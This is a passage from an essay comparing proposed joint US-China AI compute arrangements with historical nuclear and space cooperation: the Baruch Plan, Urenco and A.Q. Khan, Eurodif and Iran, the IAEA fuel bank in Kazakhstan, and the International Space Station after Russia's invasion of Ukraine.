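Acheson and other critics thought the veto Baruch was fighting over hardly mattered, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse and the others could go to war regardless of how the Security Council had voted. This argument is persuasive about war, which needs no one's permission, but less so about a shutdown that needs every keyholder's consent, because a state that cheated could block it.

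The dispute over timing was harder to solve. The United States proposed to hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and to give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but it set no dates. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with international control to follow. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, worried that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union's large armies unmatched. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

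An early step in the American sequence would be to survey the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. It would have to reveal both before learning whether the United States would continue. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Americans could have stopped at that point and kept what they had learned.

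A register of AI chips could create the same problem. China would have to disclose where its chips were, including smuggled ones, before it gained any power over American data centres. The two governments could reduce the risk by trading in small instalments, as Schelling recommended. For example, China could hand over the register for one province in exchange for a shut-off right over one American building. The negotiators of 1946 never got as far as such trades. The commission's third report concluded that working out more details was useless until the governments agreed on the principles.

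On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council, and the talks ended in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

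#### Could it have worked?

More skilful diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay that draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in August 1945 he began a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, but according to the essay he probably did not think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

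American support was weak too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant estimated three to four years, which was about right. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to bargain away a monopoly they expected to last a generation. American officials who expect a long lead in AI chips have the same reason to wait.

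*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They say the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping others from getting the bomb. That is discouraging for AI, because a race to superintelligence might never include a long period in which the two sides are equally vulnerable.

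A signed agreement would also have run into technical trouble. The consultants had relied on "denaturing", a way of contaminating nuclear fuel so that countries could use it in reactors but not easily in bombs. Baruch was sceptical, and the congressional study noted that 25 years later nobody had made the method work. Prospectors also found uranium where the experts of 1946 had not expected it. The consultants knew that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. A limit on AI training would need to be redrawn much more often.

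### Urenco and the man who copied its designs

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to set up a joint uranium enrichment business. Their company, Urenco, spins uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors need. The same machines can make bomb material if they run longer or are arranged differently.

Urenco's *Governance* describes a company owned in equal thirds by the British government, the Dutch government and a pair of German utilities. A Joint Committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises security, exports and changes of ownership but does not run the business. Each country has an enrichment plant on its own soil, so none can cut the other two off from all enrichment.

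*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that the committee decides by consensus. Any one government can therefore block the transfer of technology to a new country. The Enrichment Technology Company, a separate firm owned equally by Urenco and a French nuclear company, holds the centrifuge designs. The plants are mostly "black boxes", so the firms operating them can't see how the centrifuges inside work. A member of a pooled-compute project could likewise use a model without having its weights.

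These protections grew stricter after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. His employers gave him access to secret centrifuge documents and had him translate some from German. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with the designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

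Khan got access to Urenco through a subcontractor, so he didn't need to break into its main plant. A joint AI project would also have contractors, for cooling, software and translation, and a government might control its own scientists much better than it could control its partner's suppliers.

Even with stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan faced years of difficult manufacturing. It had to buy special metals and precision parts abroad, assemble thousands of centrifuges and learn to keep them running. A state that stole model weights would need only suitable chips to run them, so a joint AI project would have to control the chips to impose a similar delay.

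Urenco now faces a different strain. In June 2026 it announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint company from making such uranium for bombs but not for submarine reactors, and Britain could build a separate plant outside the company.

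Such a plant would probably need centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company. The treaties don't clearly let the Dutch, German or French government refuse to supply them, but any of the three could instruct its representatives in the companies to vote no. But the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco had to cooperate and that the British plan helped Dutch security. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects the partners to approve.

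So the partners can stop a military use but, as allies, have little wish to do so. If China asked a joint project to supply chips for its submarines, American officials would interpret the same treaty very differently. The episode also shows that a rule covering only the shared facility can leave a member free to use the shared technology at a neighbouring site.

### Iran's share in a French plant

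Iran once bought into a project much like Urenco. Eurodif, a French-led consortium, built a large enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France in the 1970s. The Shah's government lent $1 billion towards it and took an indirect stake of about 10%, which was meant to entitle Iran to a tenth of the output.

The plant started up in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government stopped its payments and abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear plans. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused, and the two countries spent years arguing over the contract and the loan. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest and Iran kept its stake, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

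Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium themselves. This account leaves out Iran's own part in breaking the arrangement, but it has been politically powerful. Khan's network gave Iran a way to enrich uranium itself. The first centrifuges Iran installed were based on designs stolen from the Dutch programme.

Iran could withhold money and France could withhold fuel, but the plant was in France and already running. China would be in a similar position to Iran's as a minority investor under Forethought's plan for an international AI project. If relations broke down, China might eventually get its money back without getting any computing power.

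The comparison is weaker on how quickly a refusal does harm. Iran had no working nuclear power station in the 1980s, so the missing fuel did not cut off anyone's electricity. A country that had moved its hospitals or factories onto shared compute would see them disrupted the same day it was refused access.

#### A reserve in Kazakhstan

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan was a later attempt to ease the fear that Eurodif had come to represent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, owns the bank's low-enriched uranium, which is kept at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. Donors contributed $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The bank opened in 2017 and in 2019 received its 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

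A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank, at market prices, if its normal supply has failed and it can't find another. It must also accept full IAEA safeguards and have no unresolved safeguards dispute before the agency's board. The agency fixed these conditions in advance, so a supplier that has quarrelled with a customer can't add new ones. The bank is in Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, and the IAEA signed transit agreements with both so that the fuel could leave the country.

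The IAEA's fuel bank is useful insurance for a small country with one or two reactors and good relations with the agency. It does much less for a country like Iran, whose disputes with the agency would have disqualified it for most of the past two decades. Iran also already had thousands of centrifuges when the bank opened. No country is known to have drawn on the bank, which could mean that it reassures suppliers' customers or merely that the uranium market works.

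Rivals might copy the uranium bank's fixed conditions for a shared reserve of computing power that would serve hospitals or power grids during a shutdown. But uranium can be stored in a steel cylinder for decades, whereas chips become outdated within a few years and are useless without electricity, cooling and staff. The reserve would have to be a working data centre, and its host could turn it off.

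### The space station after the invasion of Ukraine

The International Space Station comes closer to mutual dependence between rivals than any of the nuclear projects. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have run it since 1998. Drag from thin air lowers the station's orbit, so Russian engines and cargo ships regularly push it back up. American solar panels supply some of the electricity on the Russian side, and American gyroscopes keep the whole station pointing the right way. When the gyroscopes reach their limit, Russian thrusters help.

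On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States announced new sanctions on Russia's aerospace industry. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked in response who would save the International Space Station from falling out of control onto America or Europe. Russia did have the power to cut off its partners, but using it would have endangered the Russian crew and destroyed Russia's only space station.

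Cooperation on board continued. The American astronaut Mark Vande Hei flew home in a Russian capsule five weeks after the invasion. In July 2022 the two agencies agreed to keep exchanging seats, so that each would have someone on the station if the other's spacecraft stopped flying. The arrangement proved useful after a Russian capsule lost its coolant that December. NASA moved the American Frank Rubio's seat liner to a SpaceX capsule in case the crew had to leave quickly.

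Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but Russia later committed to staying until 2028. Meanwhile the Americans reduced their dependence on Russia. For the nine years before 2020, NASA had no spacecraft of its own that could carry astronauts, and it bought seats from Russia. In June 2022 an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle to bring the station down safely when it retires.

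Another space venture fared much worse in the same weeks. Roscosmos was about to launch 36 internet satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government, when it demanded that Britain sell its stake and that OneWeb promise not to let armed forces use the satellites. Britain refused, the launch did not happen, and the satellites stayed at the Russian-run spaceport in Kazakhstan. Russia lost a customer, but the project had no crew in orbit and Russia could do without OneWeb.

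Two rivals could design a data centre like the International Space Station, with one supplying the power and the other the chips, so that neither could run it alone. But the station has little military value, and no partner expects to dominate the others by leaving with part of it. AI would be closer to the OneWeb satellite network, because it is useful in war and a government could withdraw without stranding astronauts.

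The International Space Station is the best example of cooperation between Washington and Moscow, but its membership is a further warning because Washington has kept Beijing out. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China built its own station, and its crews have lived there since 2021.

### The cases side by side

| Project | Rivals or allies? | Ease of leaving | Ease of copying | Military value |
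|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (a proposal only) | Rivals | Easy for a country that seized its plants | Hard, but the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 | Very high |
| Urenco | Allies | Possible, but future centrifuges are shared | Designs easy to carry, plants slow to build | High |
| Eurodif | Partners until Iran's revolution | Hard for Iran, whose money was in France | Hard for a mere shareholder | High |
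| Kazakhstan fuel bank | Open to any state that qualifies | Easy | It shares fuel, not technology | Low |
| Space station | Both | Hard, since the parts need each other | Hard and expensive | Low |
| Joint American and Chinese compute | Rivals | Easy for a host that has other chips | Weights easy, advanced chips hard | Very high |

On most of these points, joint compute looks more like the Baruch Plan than like the projects that lasted. None of the lasting projects had hostile partners sharing a technology that either might expect to win with. Urenco's technology has high military value, but its owners are allies. Rivals do share the space station, but its technology would not decide a war.

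*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists further differences between nuclear weapons and AI, drawn from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure. It also improves so quickly that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. The difference in infrastructure has narrowed now that the largest training sites use as much electricity as a city, but private leadership and rapid change make it harder to negotiate a treaty modelled on any of these.

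Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because we learn from finding out why an old policy would not work for AI. Eurodif is a good example because an owner without physical control received nothing when its host became hostile, which matters more than the differences between uranium and chips.

#### The projects nobody remembers

Successful projects are easier to remember than abandoned ones. Urenco still sells fuel and publishes reports, and people can see the space station pass overhead, but a joint venture that collapsed after two meetings leaves only a file in an archive. Suppose governments started 20 such projects and five worked. Historians who remembered four of the successes and three of the failures would think more than half had succeeded, when only a quarter had.

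The Baruch Plan is an exception because it failed and is still famous. Guerreschi, who runs a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants Trump and Xi to succeed where Truman and Stalin did not. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues use past agreements only to show that governments can put a measure into practice, and accept that this doesn't prove the measure will work.

In 1957 and 1958, three allies, France, West Germany and Italy, secretly agreed to develop nuclear weapons technology together and to share the cost of an enrichment plant. They had already settled how much each would pay when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958. He cancelled the arrangement within weeks because he wanted a French bomb.
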